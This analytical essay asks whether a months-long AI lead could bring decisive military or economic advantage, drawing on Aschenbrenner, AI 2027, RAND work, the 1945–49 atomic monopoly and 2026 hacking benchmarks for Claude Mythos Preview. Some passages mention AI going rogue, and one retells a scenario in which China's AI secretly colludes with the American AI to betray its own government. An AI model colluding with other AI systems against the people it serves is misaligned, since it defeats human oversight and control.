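The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in *Superintelligence* (2014). Mateusz, in an essay for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition, which requires technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Later writers use milder phrases. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of a decisive economic and military advantage.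 Mateusz treats these as the same goal, but also describes a smaller lead, with which the United States could win a war against China with heavy losses but could not impose its values afterwards.

### How proponents make the case

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness supports this argument with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army was then the fourth largest in the world, was at least as large as the American-led coalition's, and had had plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

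He expects superintelligence to produce a century of such progress in less than ten years. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 year lead that he thinks decided the Gulf War, but a six-month lead would be worth only about five years. For six months to be worth 20 years, weapons would have to improve 40 times as fast as they did in the twentieth century.

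The claim about months therefore depends on a different mechanism. If AI goes very quickly from human level to far beyond it, a rival a few months behind would still have only human-level systems. The leader might then win with its first superintelligences, before deploying them widely. Aschenbrenner's examples are hacking that shuts down opposing forces, small swarms of drones that threaten every enemy leader, and new biological weapons. He calls it "plausible" that a lead of months could be decisive, and is much more confident about a lead of a couple of years.

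*AI 2027* is also more cautious about the value of a few months' lead than its reputation suggests. In the scenario's August 2027, American defence officials wonder how good AI could get at hacking, and whether "a six-month AI lead is enough to render an opponent blind and defenseless". This is a question rather than a forecast, and the officials raise others, such as whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence or go rogue. OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent at that point is two months. In their summary of the scenario, however, Kokotajlo and colleagues do claim that the leading country will by default build up a decisive technological and military advantage.

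Neither work sets out its argument as a list, but both rely on four premises:

- AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of months becomes a large gap in ability.
- The same AI speeds up weapons research, hacking and military planning.
- The leader's armed forces can field the results before the rival catches up.
- The rival cannot stop this in time.

Evidence from 2026 does not yet support the premise about AI research, as it points to progress multipliers between 1 and about 2. That could change quickly if coding and then research become fully automated. Even then, the other three premises would still be open to doubt.

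### Whether faster AI research means faster weapons

AI research is unusually easy to speed up with AI because its experiments run on computers, whereas engineers have to build and test weapons in the physical world. Suppose a missile programme takes ten years, with six spent on design and analysis and four on building and testing prototypes. AI that did the design and analysis 100 times as fast would cut the programme to just over four years, making it about 2.5 times as fast. To make the whole programme ten times as fast, building and testing would also have to shrink from four years to less than one.

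Aschenbrenner concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down, but answers that a decisive advantage does not require godlike inventions and that a billion superintelligent scientists could do a lot. This is partly convincing, because better simulations could replace some tests and better planning could get more out of existing weapons. But his argument supports a large speed-up over several years better than a decisive one within months.

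Hacking is the main exception, because it needs no factory or test range. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that cyberwarfare will be one of the first AI skills to matter between countries, partly because AI is improving so quickly at programming. The hacking models of 2026 are the best evidence for this part of the argument. But the effects in *AI 2027* are modest. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a "cyberwarfare deadlock" in December 2027, when the two sides have AIs of similar ability and both have tightened their security. Later American attacks slow Chinese AI progress by 40%, but they do not leave China blind and defenceless.

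For a lead to be decisive on the battlefield, better technology has to outweigh numbers. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, examine four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. The report recommends that American forces use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which leaves decisions to commanders on the spot.

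ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's central calculation, in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 advanced autonomous jets. The result follows from a formula that dates from the First World War:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. If 300 jets, each nine times as effective as a drone, fight 950 drones, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. Against twice as many drones, each jet would have to be about 40 times as effective as a drone to match them. The law assumes that every weapon can fire at every enemy, so it would not apply if the enemy could not detect the leader's aircraft. Where it does apply, a rival can overcome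 a better design by building many more of an older one. According to Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the United States has fallen far behind China in making drones and robots.

An enemy's nuclear forces would be the hardest for a leader to overcome. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let a leader destroy them in a first strike. In his account, better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Such an attack has to be almost perfect. If a country has 100 launchers and each has an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is still about 10%. Missile defence could intercept some of the missiles launched by the survivors, but the attacker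 could not rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy and would have to trust its AI's estimate of whether it would work.

Great superiority does not guarantee control, either. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and to North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have resisted outside contact. The island is a weak example, as Mateusz partly accepts, because industrial countries have little to gain there. The wars are better evidence, but they mostly show how hard it is to meet Bostrom's demanding standard. A government that only wanted to destroy a rival's data centres and missiles would not have to occupy the country.

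### Years to absorb, months to copy

The *fielding delay* is the time between having a technology and having armed forces that can use it. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, calls America's lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official it interviewed, thinks most military AI programmes stall between the prototype and "trusted operational use". Forces need clean data, secure places to run the software, clear rules about who may authorise what, and connections to older systems not designed for such rapid change. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons or field equipment.

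Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that rivals copy AI far faster than they copied earlier military technology. Nuclear physics has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can control it. AI methods spread through papers and open-weight models, and chips are on general sale. Dotterrer concludes that the advantage goes to whoever fields new models fastest. He puts open-weight models three months behind the leading ones, which is probably too short a lag, but his point holds at six months if militaries take years to field a model.

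The Pentagon has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline would help with planning, intelligence and hacking, but it would not produce new weapons or trained units. *The "AI RMA"*, by Daniels, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, divides a revolution in military affairs into four elements: new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating and changes to the organisation. A lead in AI directly supplies only the technology. Daniels expected AI in the near term to complete an existing revolution, in which sensors guide long-range precision weapons, more than to start another, though that judgement does not extend to superintelligence.

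Production takes time as well. Ferguson notes that American companies make only hundreds or thousands of each type of missile a year, and that a single missile can cost millions of dollars. The Chinese armed forces also plan over decades. RAND (2026) describes their AI programme as a way to match or surpass the US military by mid-century.

All this evidence comes from armed forces in peacetime, working with AI much weaker than the kind proponents have in mind. Wartime governments have moved faster. In the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run plant was producing a bomber an hour three years after the American government asked for it. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could convert industry on a comparable scale in one year, with AIs phoning every supplier and using cameras to show each worker how to install each part. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten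 that he is sceptical of the one-year figure.

### A timeline for one weapon

A long fielding delay does not cancel a lead if the follower has the same delay. Suppose the leader's AI becomes able to design a new kind of armed drone in month 0, and the follower's forward-looking gap is six months, so its AI reaches that level in month 6. Each country then needs three months for research, 12 months to build factories and drones, and three months to train its forces. The leader is ready in month 18 and the follower in month 24, still six months apart. In general,

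head start = forward-looking gap + follower's fielding delay − leader's fielding delay

The leader could therefore lose its lead if the follower's delay is shorter. The table is based on a guess that the follower's industry may need a quarter less time than the leader's, which fits Ferguson's view of Chinese manufacturing. The last row uses the three years that Willow Run took. For hacking, each country needs one month of research and one month of training, but no factories.

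| Weapon | Leader's production time | Follower's production time | Leader ready | Follower ready | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | None | None | Month 2 | Month 8 | 6 months |
| Drones, equal industry | 12 months | 12 months | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Drones, follower builds faster | 12 months | 9 months | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| Drones at Willow Run's pace, follower builds faster | 36 months | 27 months | Month 42 | Month 39 | None: follower is 3 months ahead |

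Under these assumptions, the head start disappears if production takes the leader two years or more. So the Cipher Brief's conclusion is right for weapons that take years to build, provided the follower is somewhat better at building them, but it does not hold in general.

The premise about fielding requires the leader's forces to be ready before the follower has the same AI, so it holds only if the fielding delay is shorter than the forward-looking gap. In the table, this is true only of hacking. In the two cases with one-year production, the follower's AI matches the leader's month-0 AI a full year before the first drone enters service, and the follower can spend that year designing defences.

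A faster takeoff would change the answer. If the leader's multiplier is 10 and the follower's is 2 for six months, the forward-looking gap grows to between 18 and 27 months. The leader's drones would then be ready by the time the follower's AI could design them, or months earlier. So manufactured weapons could be decisive only if the takeoff is very unequal, whereas hacking could be decisive with an ordinary six-month lead.

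A head start must also last long enough to matter. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, a three-month head start would amount to 300,000 robots and a six-month one to 600,000. In their scenario, American and Chinese AIs begin building a robot army in early 2028, and in May it is still much smaller than the human armies.

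A lead of a few months does not disarm China in either ending of *AI 2027*. In the race ending, OpenBrain is three months ahead in November 2027, but by 2029 both countries have swarms of armed drones and new missiles, and they settle with a treaty. In the slowdown ending, the American president chooses in February 2028 to race until the United States can crush China or undermine it from within, but agrees to a treaty in July. The Chinese government falls in 2030, but only after China's own AI has secretly agreed with the American one to betray it. Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently thought a rival a few months behind would have time to arm itself.

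### Sabotage, attack or a deal

The stronger the case that a lead would be decisive, the more reason a follower has to act before the leader can use it. Astral Codex Ten argues that a country that expects its rival to reach superintelligence three months sooner has to choose between giving in and doing something drastic, such as bombing data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the race to end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". In their scenario for August 2027, the Pentagon draws up a plan to attack Chinese data centres, while Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Losing Taiwan would stop the supply of new chips but leave those already in American data centres running, so it would do little to stop a leader only months from its goal.

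Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Their proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Countries would hold back from aggressive bids for sole dominance in AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage them. The proposal calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible measures, from cyberattacks and corrupting a model's training to destroying data centres or chip factories. Governments have often sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes, but the paper expresses considerable uncertainty about whether such a standoff is likely or would be stable.

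Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that the idea is practical. One difficulty is that a government has to know when to act. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal allows for. Outsiders cannot measure the American companies' unreleased models, which supports this objection. A rival might therefore act too late, or attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence.

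The type of weapon also matters, because a rival can respond during the delay before it is fielded. In the timeline, the leader's first drones arrive 18 months after its breakthrough, and satellites could see the factories being built in the meantime. A hacking campaign is ready after two months and gives the rival little to observe.

Rehman and colleagues also object on principle, calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage in response is self-defence, because such dominance could cancel the nuclear deterrence that now prevents catastrophe. This reply depends on the argument that superintelligence would bring dominance. If a few months' lead is not decisive, a government that bombed its rival's data centres would have started a war to prevent dominance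 that the lead would not have brought.

RAND researchers have proposed ways to avoid that choice. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would have the United States strengthen its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Such defences would make a lead less useful to any rival that held it.

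A follower could also try to bargain, but it has the most reason to do so when the leader has the least reason to agree. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause once it is three months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning. Aschenbrenner thinks even a signed agreement would be very unstable, because either side could break it and reach superintelligence first. His objection is strongest if a short lead is decisive. If new weapons take 18 months to field, a side that cheats gains less, and the other has longer to respond. A deal need not mean stagnation, either. Rodriguez and Cox report that under the plan in *AI 2040*, the economy would still roughly double every year.

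### A lead that grows through income

A leader might also pull ahead economically over years, without disarming anyone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* models one leader and one follower, each with its own AI ability, economic use of AI and computing infrastructure. It examines whether the leader's early advantage shrinks, as Britain's industrial lead did, or reinforces itself.

In the model, the lead can grow in three ways. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research. In a "development flywheel", wider use of AI produces data that improve the models, which leads to still wider use. In a "hardware moat", the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which earn it more income. The hardware moat can work even if the follower copies the technology fairly easily, because the follower cannot afford to build as much.

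The author ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counted an advantage as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Between 40% and 60% of runs met this test, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment could adjust. AI improving AI contributed in 96% of those runs. Only 82 runs, about 2%, reached a permanent advantage through accumulation alone, almost always through the hardware moat. These are shares of the chosen combinations of assumptions, not probabilities that a real leader would succeed.

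This route is much slower than the military argument assumes. The median time to a hundredfold gap was 14.5 years through accumulation and about ten years through an intelligence explosion, although some explosion runs took only three. The follower therefore has years to respond. One response in the model, "full stack denial", slows the leader's AI progress and restricts its ability to expand. When the follower began denial only after the leader's income was five times its own, it prevented a decisive outcome in more than 90% of accumulation cases but only 12% of intelligence explosions. Weaker measures taken earlier did better than stronger ones taken later.

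The author warns that the model tracks income, not military or geopolitical power, and leaves out allies and other countries. A hundredfold advantage in income would pay for a vast advantage in weapons, but the leader would still have to build them and train people to use them. A follower with nuclear weapons could remain dangerous to attack however far its income fell behind.

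## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had a weapon this powerful. During that time, American officials tried to forecast the forward-looking gap, meaning how long the Soviet Union still needed to build a bomb, and almost all of them overestimated it.

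### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

Most of the forecasts in the table come from the historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the intelligence agencies' forecasts come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb expected | Too late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 1951 | 2 years |
| November 1945 | Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb programme | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years |
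| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1951 | 2 years |
| October 1946 | The CIA's forerunner | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | At least 3 years |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 | Up to 16 months |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953 most probable | Nearly 4 years |

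Groves, an army engineer, had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He gave different audiences different forecasts of how long another country would take to build one. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need up to ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to 20, and in November he told the Senate that a completely secret effort would take 15 to 20.

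Physicists who had known their Soviet colleagues before the war tended to give shorter estimates. One exception was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. He wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later admitted that this was a bad guess.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), only the air force correctly predicted when the Soviets would have a bomb, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected one in the mid- to late 1950s. This is weak evidence that the air force had a better method. As Gordin points out, it was the main service for delivering atomic bombs, so a short forecast served its interests, just as a long one served the navy's.

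The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic test became less accurate over time. The first, in October 1946, gave a range of dates that began only four months after the test actually took place. By July 1948, the analysts considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, so they expected the test in five years when it was 14 months away. They repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

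### Why the forecasts were too long

The CIA's analysts estimated when the Soviet Union could build a bomb mainly from its uranium supply. A trust that Groves had set up controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. The richest American-controlled ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. In June 1947 the analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could be running at most a small reactor like the one the Americans had first operated in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four months before that date.

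They had evidence that the Soviet programme was much larger than this. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and there was no other use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and wartime aerial photographs of the works supported the informant's figures.

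The analysts calculated that this much calcium implied two large reactors, then dismissed that conclusion because the known uranium reserves could not supply them. Their reserve figures came from pre-war geological surveys, and the Soviet Union was already mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about. In July 1948 the CIA told the president, in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that the reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could make but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first. The shortage was real, and Gordin thinks it slowed the Soviet project considerably, but the analysts treated an uncertain figure as a fixed limit.

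Groves based his long forecasts on his assessment of Soviet industry. In Houghton's *(W)Archives* (2014), a DuPont official tells him that the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a copy of the American plutonium plant at Hanford. But on 1 June 1945 DuPont's president said that they could build such a plant in "at least four or five years" if they had the basic plans, which meant 1949 or 1950 at the earliest. This estimate was less pessimistic about Soviet progress than the 15 to 20 years Groves gave the Senate. Houghton attributes Groves's long forecasts to mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything the American way.

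Groves also judged what the Soviet economy could do in normal conditions. Gordin attributes Groves's error to Stalin's ability to take resources from an impoverished population and heavy industry from Eastern Europe without facing unrest at home.

Espionage also helped the Soviets, whose agents inside the Manhattan Project had passed on detailed information. Groves knew more about the spying than other forecasters but seems not to have allowed for it, and CIA analysts still believed in 1950 that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from it. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, also blames the analysts' ignorance of how far the spying went. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the dangers of imagined races, goes further, saying that the Soviets could catch up in four years only because of espionage. That claim is too strong if Gordin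 is right that uranium and industry held them up more than physics did, because stolen designs could not give them uranium ore.

The Soviet Union also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. Steury calls this advantage "incalculable". It removed the risk of spending a fortune on something impossible, but did not make the work quick. The Manhattan Project took three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster since. The Soviet Union, with a ruined economy and poor ore, took about six months longer, counting from Hiroshima. A forecaster who had assumed that the Soviet Union would match the American pace would have done better than almost everyone in the table.

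Forecasters also meant different things by "the bomb". In December 1945, Senator Arthur Vandenberg estimated "perhaps two years" for working out the science. Others meant a first test or a stockpile. Gordin argues that this vagueness let people keep repeating "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the expected date kept moving later. The forecasters' agreement looked reassuring, but their reasons often contradicted one another.

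A decade later, American forecasters made the opposite mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many feared that it was also pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Intelligence analysts had expected well over a hundred Soviet missiles to be ready by mid-1961. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, they estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, and the United States was in fact ahead. The earlier forecasts had been based on what Soviet factories could produce, with little evidence of actual production.

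### What the bombs could have done

The United States had very few bombs for most of its monopoly, as figures published by the Department of Energy (1993) show.

| Year | Bombs built | Bombs in stockpile | Total yield, in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 264 | 299 | 9.53 |

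A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, so the average bomb yielded 20,000 to 25,000 tons from 1945 to 1949 and about 32,000 tons in 1950. Some reference works give higher bomb counts. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949. The department's figures are the official ones, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013).

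In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. The stockpile passed 123 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and 466 only in 1952. The delay in fielding enough bombs had used up most of the lead.

Delivery was also difficult. Each B-29 bomber carried a single bomb and was slow compared with the jet fighters then entering service. A participant in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* cites the writer Eric Schlosser as saying that most of the dozen or so bombs available in 1948 were unusable because nobody had maintained them.

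*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a May 1949 report by a committee of American officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues), assessed the war plan TROJAN, under which bombers would make atomic attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths, four million other casualties and a loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, which the Soviet Union could eventually repair. It did not expect the attack alone to bring surrender, and thought that it would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later as it ran short of fuel.

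This was the best case, because the committee had to assume that every bomb would reach its target. At the end of 1948 the United States had fewer bombs than the plan had targets. The Soviet Union had also just lost some 27 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering. The committee still wanted the United States to be ready to use the bomb early in a war, because it saw no other way to do serious damage quickly. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the committee's findings but regarded those on morale as only informed opinion.

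The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union compliant. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. One participant in the online discussion argues that the Soviet army would have answered an attack on Moscow by invading Western Europe, and this argument fits the committee's findings. The same participant adds that much of the Soviet bomb programme was at secret sites that the Americans could not have destroyed, and that using every bomb in a first strike would have left the United States with none.

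American leaders also did not know how long their lead would last. In the summer of 1949, the CIA's most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was still almost four years away. Soviet statements were no help, since the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had hinted in November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, that the bomb was no longer a secret.

### Whether more bombs or more will would have been enough

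Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann, a RAND consultant from 1948, favoured a preventive war because he thought a Soviet arsenal would make a more destructive war inevitable. Dialogue Review describes how the United States could have become an unchallengeable world government by building up its arsenal, then threatening a first strike and carrying it out if necessary.

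Another participant in the online discussion argues that this would have worked. The stockpile was small because the country had stopped producing for war, and a government that meant to use the bomb would have kept building bombs and fighting for control of the air. It could have forced a surrender by destroying only the capital and the main centres of war production. Afterwards no country could have refused American inspectors, so the monopoly could have lasted.

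The production figures partly support this. The United States built 11 bombs in 1946 and 1947 together, and 123 in 1949. If it had built 123 a year from the start of 1946, it would have had about 370 by the end of 1948. That is an upper limit, because larger plants and better designs took time. The committee also thought follow-up attacks could add to the damage, so a much larger arsenal might have been decisive. The same participant's claim that the dozen bombs of 1948 would have been enough, if properly maintained, is much harder to believe, since the committee did not expect surrender even after successful attacks on 70 cities.

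To exploit its monopoly more fully, the United States would have had to start a war and kill millions of people. A third participant suggests that this was politically unacceptable, and adds that whether a lead is decisive depends partly on what its holder is prepared to do.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In a paper on international security, OpenAI suggests that the closest historical parallel to AI may be the start of the Cold War, when several powerful new technologies made governments rethink their security. Gordin sees forecasters again working without information that rival organisations keep secret, though companies now hold most of it instead of armed forces. Forecasters in the 1940s had an easier task because they were watching one country try to build one device that the Americans already understood, whereas people who forecast human-level AI do not agree on what would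 count as having it.

A rival's success in building superintelligence would also be harder to detect than the Soviet atomic test was. American aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive material from the test, and President Truman announced it within a month, though some senior officials still did not believe it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that superintelligence would probably leave no such trace, and that its own developers might take time to recognise it. The article also predicts that AI will affect the balance of power more slowly than the bomb did, because economies and armed forces can take years to absorb a general technology. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligent system might also pursue its own goals.

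Von Neumann's argument for a preventive war may have a counterpart in AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a country is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from gaining one, though they think both are unlikely.

One participant in the online discussion rejects the comparison with the bomb because the United States needed years to mass-produce bombs, while anyone with a finished program can copy it almost for free. The objection holds for hacking but not for weapons that must be built in factories.

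## Claude Mythos Preview and the lead in hacking ability

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a lead in hacking ability and tried to use it to improve security. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at breaking into software to sell to the public. It shared the model with 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to repair their systems before anyone else had a similar model. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million of free use for the programme, which it describes in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

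Hacking takes two skills, finding a flaw in a program and turning that flaw into a working attack, which is called *exploitation*. An attacker needs both, but a defender can repair a flaw without exploiting it. Anthropic claimed a leap in both, but outside evidence supports the claim much better for exploitation.

### What "seven months ahead of trend" means

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a version of the ECI for hacking. Scores had followed a roughly linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored as high as the trend would have reached seven months later, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, was two to three months ahead of the trend.

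At the old pace, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early November 2026, with the full interval running from July 2026 to May 2027. This compares the model with the industry's past progress, not with any rival. If the trend is at 100 points in April and rises by two points a month, a model that scores 114 that month is seven months ahead of trend, whether its closest rival scores 112 or 90.

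Going by Epoch's two figures, the difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly equal to four or five months of progress at the old pace. OpenAI would need that long to close the gap only if it kept to that pace, and GPT-5.5 was already a sign that it was moving faster.

The size of a lead over a trend also depends on which trend an analyst uses. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% success, in hours of an expert's time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A model that could handle tasks four times as long as expected would be two doublings ahead, which is 16 months on the first estimate and just over nine on the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both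 trends, but UK AISI could not say by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt.

Some early reports found that Mythos Preview had no lead over GPT-5.5. Epoch attributes much of the confusion to there being two versions of the model. Several evaluators had tested an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received. Scores on many of the tests were also close to the maximum, which hid the difference.

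Epoch had no suitable benchmark for finding flaws, so it relied on public records. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times that level in May. The increase could reflect a better model or much more searching, which Anthropic was paying for. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

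### How long the lead lasted

*ExploitBench*, the test on which Kimi K3 lagged badly, gives the clearest record of how rivals caught up. It awards up to 16 points for progress on each of 41 known flaws, and a model's score is its average share of those points. The American scores in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), and the Chinese scores come from tests by UK AISI and CAISI, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

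| Model | Announced in 2026 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April | 47.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26 June | 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 32.2% |

Measured against OpenAI, the "seven months" lead of April lasted 80 days. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the model "competitive with Mythos Preview" on this test while using about a third as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived more than four months before the old trend would have produced a model of that level. Anthropic's lead over that trend was still growing slightly, because Mythos 5 had come out 17 days earlier.

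The scores are comparable only if the evaluators ran the test in similar ways. When the benchmark came out in May, The Decoder reported averages of 9.90 points out of 16 (62%) for Mythos Preview and 5.51 (34%) for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's later figures, both models score 12 to 14 percentage points higher, but the gap between them is almost unchanged. Mixing the two sets of figures would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look well ahead of Mythos Preview. The British and American institutes found an average of 76.2% for the most capable American models, close to OpenAI's figures, so the Chinese scores are probably comparable with OpenAI's.

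Other tests give different dates for when OpenAI caught up. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported in June that a specialised OpenAI model had scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Epoch considers that test almost saturated, so the difference means little. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview solved 157 (17%) within two hours and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). OpenAI later reported 24.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same time limit. It also reported 15.1% for GPT-5.5, so its conditions were slightly more favourable, but not by enough to explain Sol's lead over Mythos Preview.

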